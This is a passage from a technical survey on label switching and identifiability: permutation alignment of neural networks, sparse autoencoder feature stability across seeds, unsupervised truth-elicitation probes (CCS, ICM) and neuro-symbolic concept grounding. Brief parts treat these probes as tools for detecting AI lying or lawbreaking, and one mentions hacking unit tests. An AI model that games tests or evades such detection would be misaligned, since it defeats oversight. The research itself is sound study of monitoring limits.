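These figures hold only if the labels are independent. If someone has the two categories the wrong way round and gives five labels, they repeat one mistake five times, and the formula would give odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the wrong labelling.

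### Components that do not match the categories

All of this assumes that each of the labeller's categories is one component of the mixture. The software package *SSLfmm* (2025), for example, associates each class with one component. The unlabelled data do not guarantee such a match. Dan and colleagues allow for a mismatch. Their bound on the classifier's error includes a term for the distance between the fitted mixture and the true classes, and more labelled or unlabelled data will not remove that term.

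In Kunkel and Peruggia's last example, a 24-year-old man wearing a motion sensor performed 15 kinds of simulated fall and 15 everyday activities, five times each. A mixture with five components divided the recordings by how violent the movement was, which did not quite match whether he fell. Forward falls caused by a trip had a 78% probability of belonging to component 2, and stumbles without a fall had a 62% probability. Sideways falls while getting up had a 95% probability of belonging to component 1. The mixture worked well for Kunkel and Peruggia, who wanted to describe the groups. But an engineer who used one recorded fall from a trip to name component 2 "fall" would count most stumbles as falls and miss most of those sideways falls.

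The doctor could make a worse mistake if the blood measurement differs between men and women but has nothing to do with the illness, which affects 10% of each. A two-component mixture will then separate the sexes. If the one confirmed patient is a man, the model will label the men "ill". Among 500 men and 500 women, it will misclassify 450 healthy men and 50 ill women, half of everyone. It will also give each of these wrong labels a probability near 1, and more blood measurements will only push that probability closer to 1.

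One remedy is to allow more components than labelled categories. *Parsimonious Mixtures of Skewed Bilinear Factor Analyzers* (2026) gives a likelihood for this case but analyses only the usual case, with equal numbers of components and labelled categories. Extra components can represent an unlabelled group, but they will not help the doctor if the measurement carries no information about the illness.

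More labelled cases can expose the mismatch, but only if the analyst checks how many of the labels agree with the components. Suppose the doctor tests 100 people, expects 80% of the labels to be right, and finds that 55 agree with calling the men ill and 45 with calling the women ill. The formula gives odds of 4¹⁰, about a million to 1, in favour of calling the men ill, because it compares only those two labellings and does not allow for both being wrong. If either were right, about 80 labels should agree with it, and 55 is more than six standard deviations below that. Either the test is little better than guessing, or the components do not correspond to the ill and the healthy.

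## Matching features between neural networks, 2022 to 2026

Machine learning researchers also use relabelling algorithms to match hidden units or learned features between separately trained neural networks. Two training runs take the place of two posterior draws. Reordering can match the runs only if they contain the same units or features. If one run has learned something the other has not, the algorithm will still produce a pairing, just as a mixture model will still produce two components when neither corresponds to an illness.

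### Reordering hidden units

A hidden layer takes an input x and computes h = σ(Wx + b). Each unit has one row of the weight matrix W and one entry of b, and σ applies the same function to every unit separately. The next layer then computes Vh + c. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the units, and let Pᵀ be its transpose, which puts them back. Since σ treats all units alike, σ(PWx + Pb) = Pσ(Wx + b), and therefore

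VPᵀ σ(PWx + Pb) + c = V σ(Wx + b) + c

Reordering the units of a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the network's output for any input, as Robert Hecht-Nielsen noted in 1990. A layer of 512 units has 512! possible orderings, and a network with three such layers has about 10 to the power 3,498.

Averaging two networks can therefore go wrong in the same way as averaging draws. A network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value of x as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with input weights of 1 and −1 and both output weights equal to 1. Swapping the units changes the input weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the function the same. If we average the two sets of weights, both input weights become 0, and the network outputs 0 for every x.

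### Aligning whole networks

In 2021 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that permutations account for most of the apparent distance between separately trained networks. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, tested this by matching units in three ways, using their activations on the same data, using their weights, or training the permutation. Matching by weights maximises the sum of products of corresponding weights, which is pivotal reordering with one network as the pivot. This matching is harder than relabelling a mixture, because permuting one layer also reorders the weights of the next. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that no efficient exact method exists unless P = NP, so they permute one layer at a time, using the Hungarian algorithm or a similar routine, until the sum stops increasing.

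They judged the result by the loss barrier, which is the highest loss on the straight line between the two sets of weights, minus the average loss of the two networks. After matching, the barrier fell to zero for networks trained on handwritten digits and for very wide image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, it fell by 67%. A barrier remained between networks of ordinary width. The search might have missed a better permutation, and there were too many permutations to rule that out.

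Later work has extended the method without removing this limit. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) still found large barriers at the standard width and at twice that. At 16 times the standard width, moving a tenth of the way from one network towards its aligned partner raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving the same distance towards an unaligned partner lowered it by 0.07 points, so the alignment captures something real.

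Transformers, the networks behind language models, have symmetries beyond permutations. In many of them, one can rotate the main stream of activations and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, trained small image transformers on CIFAR-10 and found a barrier of 1.69 without alignment, 0.45 with learned permutations, and zero when they also learned a rotation. For two small language models of the GPT-2 type, the barriers were 4.35, 1.58 and 0.41. With permutations alone, these networks would have seemed much more different than they were.

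A low barrier also doesn't prove that each matched pair of units does the same job. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) attributes successful merging to the two models' computations running almost independently inside the merged network. If that is right, merging may work best in wide networks partly because they have room for both computations.

### Sparse autoencoders

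Single hidden units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers who want to interpret a network usually look for features elsewhere. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model trained on the activations of the first. It approximates an activation vector h by a weighted sum of learned directions:

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_F d_F

Each direction dⱼ has length one, and its coefficient zⱼ is zero or positive. An encoder computes the coefficients from h, and nearly all of them are zero for any h. Some versions achieve this by penalising the sum of the coefficients, while TopK versions keep only the k largest. A feature is a direction together with the encoder weights that determine when it is active. Researchers name it by looking at the inputs that activate it.

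Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ, plus any penalty. Neither term depends on the order of the features, so a dictionary of 16,384 features has 16,384! equally good numberings, a number about 62,000 digits long. A label such as "Feature 12314" therefore identifies a feature only within one trained autoencoder.

To compare two autoencoders with directions d₁, …, d_F and e₁, …, e_F, researchers look for the permutation π that maximises

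cos(d₁, e_π(1)) + cos(d₂, e_π(2)) + … + cos(d_F, e_π(F))

where the cosine is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. This is an assignment problem again. If the second autoencoder is a shuffled copy of the first, the best permutation undoes the shuffle and every cosine is 1.

### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, applied this to pairs of autoencoders that saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the decoder directions and the encoder weights separately. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

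Autoencoders trained with different random seeds shared 42% of their 32,768 features on Pythia 160M, a small language model, and only 30% of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. The share of features found in only one autoencoder fell slowly as more were trained, and was still about 35% with nine seeds on Pythia.

Some of these unshared features, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test. Its assigned partner in the other autoencoder responded to single characters or short groups of characters inside longer words, and the two had an alignment of only 0.10. Someone who had trained only the other autoencoder would probably not have found the country-name feature.

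The 30% figure depends on the autoencoders and how they are trained. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with smaller dictionaries, fewer active features and longer training, and with penalty-based autoencoders instead of TopK. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should prioritize consistency, and report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features for TopK autoencoders on a language model with suitable design choices. This average is not directly comparable to the 30%, which is a share of features. For example, an average of 0.80 could mean that 60% of matched pairs have a similarity of 1 and the rest 0.5.

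*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average and the share side by side, which seems the better practice.

### Different features in the same space

A missing feature might mean that the second autoencoder has learned nothing about that part of the activations. It might also have described the same part with other directions. Take four features that point along the axes of a four-dimensional space, and suppose another run learns these four instead:

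½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, −1, −1, 1)

The new directions are also at right angles to one another and span the same space as the old ones. But each new direction has a cosine of ½ or −½ with every old one, so no permutation produces any matches at the 0.7 threshold.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked for this in 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, trained on the seventh layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. The average was about 75%. Some 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. (The test ignores encoder weights, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia.)

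The unstable features were also active less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Automatic descriptions of unstable features used the word "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that switching off stable features worsened the reconstruction much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones.

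Unstable features seldom recurred individually, but together they spanned similar directions in each run. The main directions of one run's unstable set accounted for another run's unstable set nearly as well as for the set they came from. By a measure called effective rank, the unstable sets used 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable sets. Two unrelated sets that large would still overlap considerably by chance. Stronger evidence is that a classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their directions in one run did about as well on other runs.

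Gerasimov and colleagues showed in a simulation that the mechanism can work. They made 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 with generic directions and 20 confined to a single plane, and generated each activation by adding eight of the features. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, though the runs broadly agreed on the region that contained them. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises the same way.

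No relabelling algorithm can fix this, because the second run's features are not just the first run's features renumbered. Relabelling fails in the same way on a posterior whose modes are not copies of one another.

### Similar function without the same features

Two autoencoders can also do their job equally well with different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked when an autoencoder trained on part of the data learns the same features as one trained on all of it. They measure the difference between two dictionaries by

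min over P of ‖D − D′P‖

where the columns of D and D′ are the decoder directions, P is a permutation matrix, and the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. Like Stephens's loss, this takes the best relabelling before it counts any error. They proved that the distance approaches zero as the data grow, for any fixed fraction of the data, and that the same holds for the encoder, under four conditions:

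- Both runs have the same long-run objective.
- With enough data, the loss measured on either sample approaches its long-run value for all parameter settings at once.
- Training gets close to the best achievable loss.
- All the best solutions contain the same features up to permutation, clearly separated from any alternative.

The last condition is identifiability up to permutation. Normal mixtures satisfy it, but for learned features it is an assumption, and the measurements across seeds give reason to doubt it. Paulo and Belrose instead attribute the differences between seeds to a failure of the training condition, since the loss has many local optima where a run can get stuck. Longer training does not settle which explanation is right. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, but runs stuck in local optima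 would also level off.

Ghosh and colleagues trained four kinds of autoencoder on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each with a version trained on 500 million, keeping the number of training steps fixed. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B. "Same partner" is the share of features for which the encoder and decoder matchings agree, and "shared" also requires both cosines to exceed 0.7. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that keeps the largest coefficients across a whole batch. ReLU autoencoders use a penalty.

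| Training tokens | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

With 5 million tokens, the BatchTopK autoencoder preserved the language model's predictions nearly as well as the full version did, but only one feature in 45 met the strict test. Several other measures of usefulness hardly changed with the amount of data, or rose and fell without a clear pattern. Checking only the reconstruction would not have revealed that the features were different.

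Agreement on a partner is weak evidence by itself that two features mean the same thing. In one pair with moderate alignment, the feature from the small run responded to medical topics, particularly cancer, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions, code and lists. Even the strict figures may overstate how well features match across seeds. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the matched features have the same number in both autoencoders (2782 and 1507). This is very unlikely to happen by chance with more than 16,000 features, so the runs probably began from the same random weights.

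### Removing a feature and its match

Cosines compare what two features are made of. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared what happens when each is removed. The experiments used DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn an image into a list of vectors. Li subtracted one feature's contribution at a chosen layer, ran the rest of the network, and recorded the change δ in the output. Doing the same with the feature's match from another seed gave a second change, δ′. The pair passed if

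‖δ′ − δ‖² / ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25

which means that the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first. The bound is a matter of choice, and a stricter one lowers the pass rates.

In each of three settings, Li trained five autoencoders, sampled 128 features from each and matched each sampled feature with one feature in each of the other four autoencoders, giving 2,560 pairs per setting. The last column replaces the single match with a weighted sum of all the features in the other autoencoder, with the weights fitted on separate images.

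| Setting | Both cosines above 0.7 | Passed | Passed with weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 features | 512 | 304 (12%) | 345 |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 features | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,104 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 features | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) | 1,852 |

The passes were not due to chance. None of 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches among the features, and none passed when the second autoencoder had random directions that stayed fixed during training.

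Every pair that passed in these settings had both cosines above 0.7, but in the first row 208 of the 512 pairs with cosines that high still failed. Two features can point in the same direction but be active on different parts of an image. Li tested an extreme case by keeping every direction in an autoencoder and reassigning the encoder weights among the features. All the matched directions were then identical, but none of 640 pairs passed.

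At the edited layer itself, the corresponding error has a simple formula:

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between the two lists of coefficients across image patches, and r is the ratio of the lists' sizes. If the directions are identical and the coefficients equally large overall (c = r = 1), but ρ is 0.8, the error is 0.4 and the pair fails. A rule based on this error mispredicted the result at the output for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, while a rule based on the encoder and decoder cosines was wrong for 57 to 86. The error-based rule also takes little computation because it does not require running the later layers, though Li added it after seeing the main results.

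The pass rates might rise with more data. Li trained each autoencoder on only 4,000 images, or at most about a million patches. Ghosh and colleagues found that, in language models, few features recur when data are scarce.

### Splitting, merging and usefulness

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that one-to-one matching is the wrong way to compare runs. One run might have a single feature for French legal text where another has one feature for French and one for legal text. Neither is wrong, and the two dictionaries may contain the same information overall. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, connected the low overlap with this kind of splitting in a blog post on the same question.

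Splitting surely happens, but it doesn't seem to explain most of the mismatches. If it did, Li's weighted sums should have matched many of the features that lacked a good single match, but at most 11 passed out of the 544 to 2,048 such features in each setting. Gerasimov and colleagues also let several features share one partner, and found almost the same set of matches as with one-to-one matching. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* describes larger autoencoders as learning some features similar to those in smaller ones and some that are entirely novel. However, Li's test was on images, and splitting may matter more in language models.

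A better defence is that a feature can be useful without recurring. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, the penalty-based autoencoders had almost no unstable features, but they explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for a TopK version with about as many features active. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from the features that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, these came close to the usual reconstruction quality, so stability need not reduce quality much if there is enough compute for several runs. During that training, some features drifted towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

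Whether instability matters depends on how the features are used. An engineer who wants to remove one behaviour can test a feature directly, whether or not another seed would have produced it. But some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and use the list to verify, for example, that the model will never lie. For that, the list must not change with the random seed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, advises researchers to report stability across seeds and to present their features as one valid approximate decomposition among several. This advice seems right, and it rules out treating an orphan's name as the name of something the model uses.

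Researchers can't name a feature from its recurrence either. They often have a language model describe the inputs that activate the feature, then test whether the description predicts further activations. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Very few of the features recurred, but descriptions of the features could still score highly. Li tried to find out whether features that passed the removal test also kept their names in the other autoencoder, but could name too few features from the available object annotations to tell.

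## Telling true from false without labels, 2022 to 2026

Truth might seem easier to identify than other features because it obeys rules of logic. For example, a statement and its negation cannot both be true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used this rule to look for truth in the activations of language models without labelled examples. They wanted a method that would still work when a model's output is false or people cannot check it.

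### Contrast-consistent search

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers record the language model's activations for both. They then subtract the average for all "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for "No", so that the final word does not separate the texts by itself. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, converts the adjusted activations φ into a probability that the text is true:

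p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ·φ + b)))

Training adjusts θ and b. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text, the loss for one question is

L = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second term is included because a probe could achieve that by always outputting one half.

Reversing the signs of θ and b replaces every p with 1 − p. The first term becomes (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)², which equals its original value. If the probabilities add up to one, then 1 − p⁺ is p⁻ and 1 − p⁻ is p⁺, so the second term is also unchanged. The loss therefore cannot be used to tell a probe that calls true statements true from one that calls them false.

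If the probabilities do not add up to one, the second term can change. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.05, while their complements, 0.1 and 0.8, have a loss of 0.02. The loss favours lower probabilities in general, so this difference does not help identify the true side. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, removed this bias by using the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ in the second term, which makes the symmetry exact.

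### Choosing the true side

Burns and colleagues tried both ways of naming the two sides on each test set and reported the higher accuracy. Like the renumbering in Papastamoulis's package, this requires the correct answers. It inflates the scores only slightly, since a probe that guessed at random on 400 balanced questions would average about 52% instead of 50%. Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for prompting the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on labelled examples. CCS therefore found a division related to truth, but Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to decide which side to call true.

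Burns and colleagues also described a way to tell which side of the probe is true without labels, which they considered possible in principle but did not use in their evaluations. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "Paris is in Spain" on opposite sides. One of them must be false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement, and the side where the probe puts that statement is the false side. The word "and" would determine which side is which, because exchanging true and false throughout would turn "and" into "or". The method works only if the activations reflect the difference between "and" and "or".

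*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) tests whether CCS probes remain coherent when statements are rephrased with the opposite polarity. This is not enough to establish which of a probe's outputs means "true", because a probe with true and false exchanged should be just as coherent.

### Many features fit the same loss

Farquhar and colleagues showed that the ambiguity is much larger than a choice between two names. Let h be any yes-or-no feature of the questions, with values 1 and 0, whether or not it has anything to do with truth. If p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the two probabilities add up to one and the smaller is zero, so the loss is zero.

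In the following invented example, each prompt ends with an irrelevant word. The last three columns give p⁺ for three probes, all with zero loss:

| Question | Last word | Correct answers | Answers reversed | "Yes" after Banana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Banana | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Is 2 + 2 = 5? | Banana | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Is Paris in France? | Shed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is ice hotter than steam? | Shed | 0 | 1 | 0 |

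A correct label for the first question rules out the reversed probe but not the Banana probe, which matches that label. One label would be enough if the only choice were between two names, but the loss is a sum over questions, and exchanging p and 1 − p for any one question leaves that question's term unchanged. With n questions, 2ⁿ sets of answers therefore have the same loss. Farquhar and colleagues proved that this holds for any starting probe under the symmetric loss, even if its probabilities are not 0 or 1.

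The theorems do not show that training would find such probes, or that a linear probe could represent them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews and gave the prompts to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell to 50%. Many CCS probes instead separated the two words perfectly, and two standard methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, separated them nearly perfectly.

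A more realistic version of the experiment randomly inserted either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched, so the experiment doesn't prove that the probes tracked a character's beliefs.

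Another experiment is the best evidence that choosing the right side is not enough. In the prompt, Alice identified the topics of texts correctly, except that she refused to say "company" because she was an anti-capitalist. The researchers used correct answers on the other topics to choose each probe's true side. Nearly half the CCS probes still gave Alice's wrong answers about companies, although they differed from the rest only in their random starting values. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic.

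Collin Burns had suggested that few features would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because features for the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict text from the internet. Labels could still eliminate most irrelevant features, since a feature unrelated to truth has only a 1 in 512 chance of matching ten correct labels, even if either of its two values can be called "true". But a feature for what most people believe would match every label that people get right, so adding more such labels would not separate it from truth.

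### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use the language model itself to label examples. Each prompt contains a claim followed by "I think this Claim is", and the model predicts "True" or "False". Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labels with the highest score

U = α × (sum over i of log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples)) − number of contradictions

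where xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label and α is a weight, usually between 20 and 50. The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the others. Giving every claim the same label could also achieve this, so the second part counts pairs of labels that break a simple rule, such as two different answers to a maths problem both being true.

The search starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. At each step it picks an example, assigns it the more probable label given the other labelled examples, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the new labels if the score rises and occasionally if it falls, as in simulated annealing.

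### What reversing every label does to the score

Unlike the CCS loss, this score generally changes when every label is reversed. Wen and colleagues report no experiment that reverses every label, but one of their examples shows why the score would change. It pairs the claim that honesty is more harmless than lying with the opposite claim, and does the same for writing correct code and hacking unit tests. Exactly one claim in each pair must be true, and the reversed labels also satisfy this constraint. The score still favours the correct labels because the model learned what "True" and "False" mean from its pretraining text, and so gives "True" a higher probability after the claims in favour of honesty and correct code.

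The rule about contradictions also helps tell true from false in maths problems. If four solutions to a problem give different answers, labelling one true and three false is consistent. Reversing the labels marks three different answers as true, which produces three contradictory pairs.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, measured how far examples in a prompt can reverse the meanings of label words. With eight correctly labelled movie reviews in the prompt, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model classified 92.5% of new reviews correctly. When "POS" and "NEG" were swapped in the examples, accuracy fell to 47.4%, about what guessing would give. If the words had been arbitrary names, the model would have adopted the swap, and accuracy would have been about 7.5%.

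Krishna Kumar notes that earlier work found much larger models could learn reversed labels. This might make ICM's direction less secure in stronger models, because the first part of its score measures how well the model predicts each label from all the others. Suppose a model initially gives the ordinary meanings a 99% probability and the reversed meanings 1%, and updates on the examples it sees. After a thousand reversed labels in the prompt, it would predict the next reversed label almost as confidently as it would predict a correct label after a thousand correct ones. The first part of the score would then be nearly the same for both directions.

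Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, analyse a related score that avoids this. It is the joint probability of all the labels, found by multiplying the probability of the first label by that of the second given the first, and so on. For the same idealised model, the correct labels would remain 99 times as probable as the reversed ones, however many labels there were. Qiu and colleagues argue that the supervision in such methods is already in the pretrained model, which makes the procedure semi-supervised. This seems right, and it explains how a method can get the names the right way round without any labels for its task.

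### Results and failures

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on the labels that ICM produced and compared them with models trained on correct labels. For CCS they reported the better of the two sides and the best layer, while ICM had to find the right side itself:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Spotting misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
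| Predicting an author's gender | not reported | 79.7% | 80.5% |

On Alpaca, where the task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses, ICM scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for training on labels from crowd workers and 53.0% for CCS. When all of ICM's initial labels were wrong, its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

The TruthfulQA result is weaker than it looks because its consistency rule used the answer key, as Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. The rule required two answers to the same question to get the same predicted label if their correct labels matched, and opposite labels otherwise. The algorithm therefore started with each question's answers correctly split into two groups and only had to choose which group was true. The rule doesn't explain the whole result, since Wen and colleagues found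 that performance was only moderately worse without it.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the official code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. A simpler method, which repeatedly used the model's predictions as examples for the next round and enforced consistency, closed 83% to 100% of the gap between prompting without examples and prompting with many correctly labelled ones. Even randomly labelled examples closed 53% to 93% of the gap, which supports the view that pretraining supplies most of the information.

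ICM fails when pretraining does not supply the concept. When Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers poems that mention the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better, ICM did no better than chance. A forum post announcing the method, also called *unsupervised elicitation of language models*, acknowledges that people must still provide a task description or a set of principles.

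The division can also be coherent without matching the intended concept. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, applies ICM to moral judgements. A commenter on the forum post tried a similar experiment on everyday dilemmas and had the model explain its labels. In the model's explanation, one side stood for restraint, self-care and keeping to principles, and the other for assertiveness, duty and taking risks for a moral end. Neither description means "right" or "wrong", though this is only one informal trial.

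### When another feature is more prominent

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a prompt's wording is enough to select the intended concept. The test used political statements labeled separately for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, every method except ensembles that combined many PCA directions still gave predictions that agreed more with political leaning than with correctness.

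These failures occurred even though Canavan and colleagues used correct labels to choose which side of each unsupervised probe counted as true. A probe trained on correct labels from an easier task, comparing numbers, also followed political leaning. Canavan and colleagues used repeated prompting instead of ICM, which takes more compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy.

On maths problems, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues think the character's agreement has a larger effect because it is more prominent in the model's activations. They also tried the method from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which groups activations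 into clusters and normalises each cluster separately to reduce the influence of distracting features. Using this method did not change their conclusions.

The methods also gave confident answers when there was no fact to find. In a mixture of maths solutions and statements about what governments ought to do, they gave the political statements scores about as extreme as those for the maths, so a researcher could not tell from the scores alone which ones reflected a fact.

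Canavan and colleagues could measure all these errors because they had the correct labels. They warn that if someone used such a method to detect an AI system breaking the law in ways people would not notice, they would have no labels to check the method against, and its failure could go undetected until it caused serious harm.

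## Right predictions from wrong concepts, 2023 to 2026

Logical rules can also connect several concepts to an outcome that people can observe. Neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with formal logic, uses such rules to learn concepts. A neural network called the concept extractor maps an input such as a dashcam image to named concepts such as "red light" and "pedestrian". A rule layer then uses fixed rules written by people to turn those concepts into a prediction such as "stop".

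Developers usually train these models only on final predictions, because annotating every concept in every image is expensive. The training data therefore show that the car should have stopped, but not why. Such a model can get every prediction right while getting the concepts wrong, as Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*.

### Pedestrians and red lights

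In their main example, a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Suppose the extractor gives an image a 0.9 probability of containing a red light and a 0.2 probability of containing a pedestrian. DeepProbLog, a widely studied system of this kind, adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of concepts that require a stop. If it treats the two concepts as independent, the result is

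P(stop) = 1 − (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.92

Training raises this number if the car should have stopped and lowers it if not. But swapping the two probabilities also gives 0.92, so an extractor that always reports red lights as pedestrians and pedestrians as red lights gets the same score as a correct one on every image. More images would not help distinguish the two extractors, just as more data do not help decide how to number the components of a mixture.

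The mistake costs nothing until someone changes the rule. Suppose the developers reuse the extractor in an ambulance, which in an emergency may pass red lights but must still stop for pedestrians:

| Scene | Ordinary rule, either extractor | Emergency rule, correct concepts | Emergency rule, exchanged concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | go | go | go |
| Red light only | stop | go | stop |
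| Pedestrian only | stop | stop | go |
| Both | stop | stop | stop |

If the two concepts are swapped, an ambulance in an emergency waits at a red light when nobody is in the road and drives on when a pedestrian is there. Another extractor might report a red light for either hazard and never report a pedestrian. It would also make every ordinary prediction correctly, but in an emergency the ambulance would never stop for pedestrians.

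### Names that other rules rely on

The word "pedestrian" has a meaning before anyone fits the model, unlike the number given to a mixture component, and the people who write the rules use the word in that sense.

Marconato and colleagues think this makes the problem easy to overlook. In an ordinary logic program, a symbol means whatever the programmer uses it to mean. A programmer adding two digits might define ten symbols for the left digit and ten for the right, then write the rule of addition. If a neural network supplies the values of these symbols, it can use the first ten for the right digit and the other ten for the left, and every sum will still be correct.

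Wrong concepts that lead to right predictions do no harm if people want only the predictions, as Marconato and colleagues acknowledge. Label switching was likewise harmless when analysts used a mixture only for prediction. But developers often choose neuro-symbolic models because they also want to read the explanations or reuse the concepts. If a car's concepts of pedestrian and red light are exchanged, it will still stop for a pedestrian, but its explanation will be that the light was red.

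Formal verification can fail in a worse way. Suppose an engineer uses software to prove that the ambulance always stops when there is a pedestrian. The software can check only the concept named "pedestrian", and the emergency rule requires a stop whenever that concept is present. The proof would succeed even though the ambulance drives on when there is a real pedestrian.

### Why final predictions cannot identify the concepts

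A concept vector is a list of values, one for each concept. For example, (1, 0) could stand for a red light and no pedestrian. Let f*(x) be the true concept vector for input x, f(x) the one that the extractor reports, and β the rule. With unlimited data, a model has the highest possible score exactly when

β(f(x)) = β(f*(x))

for every input that can occur, apart from a set of inputs with probability zero.

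Marconato and colleagues give a short proof that this does not determine f if the rule produces the same answer for different concept vectors. Take two such vectors, c and c′, where c is the true vector for some of the inputs. Now define an extractor that is correct except on those inputs:

f(x) = c′ if f*(x) = c, and f(x) = f*(x) otherwise

Since β(c′) = β(c), every final prediction is still correct. The new extractor has the highest possible score, but it is wrong about every input whose true vector is c.

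The proof assumes that the neural network can represent this second extractor. It shows that the training objective does not favor the correct extractor, but not that training will find a wrong one. Experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

### Counting the shortcuts

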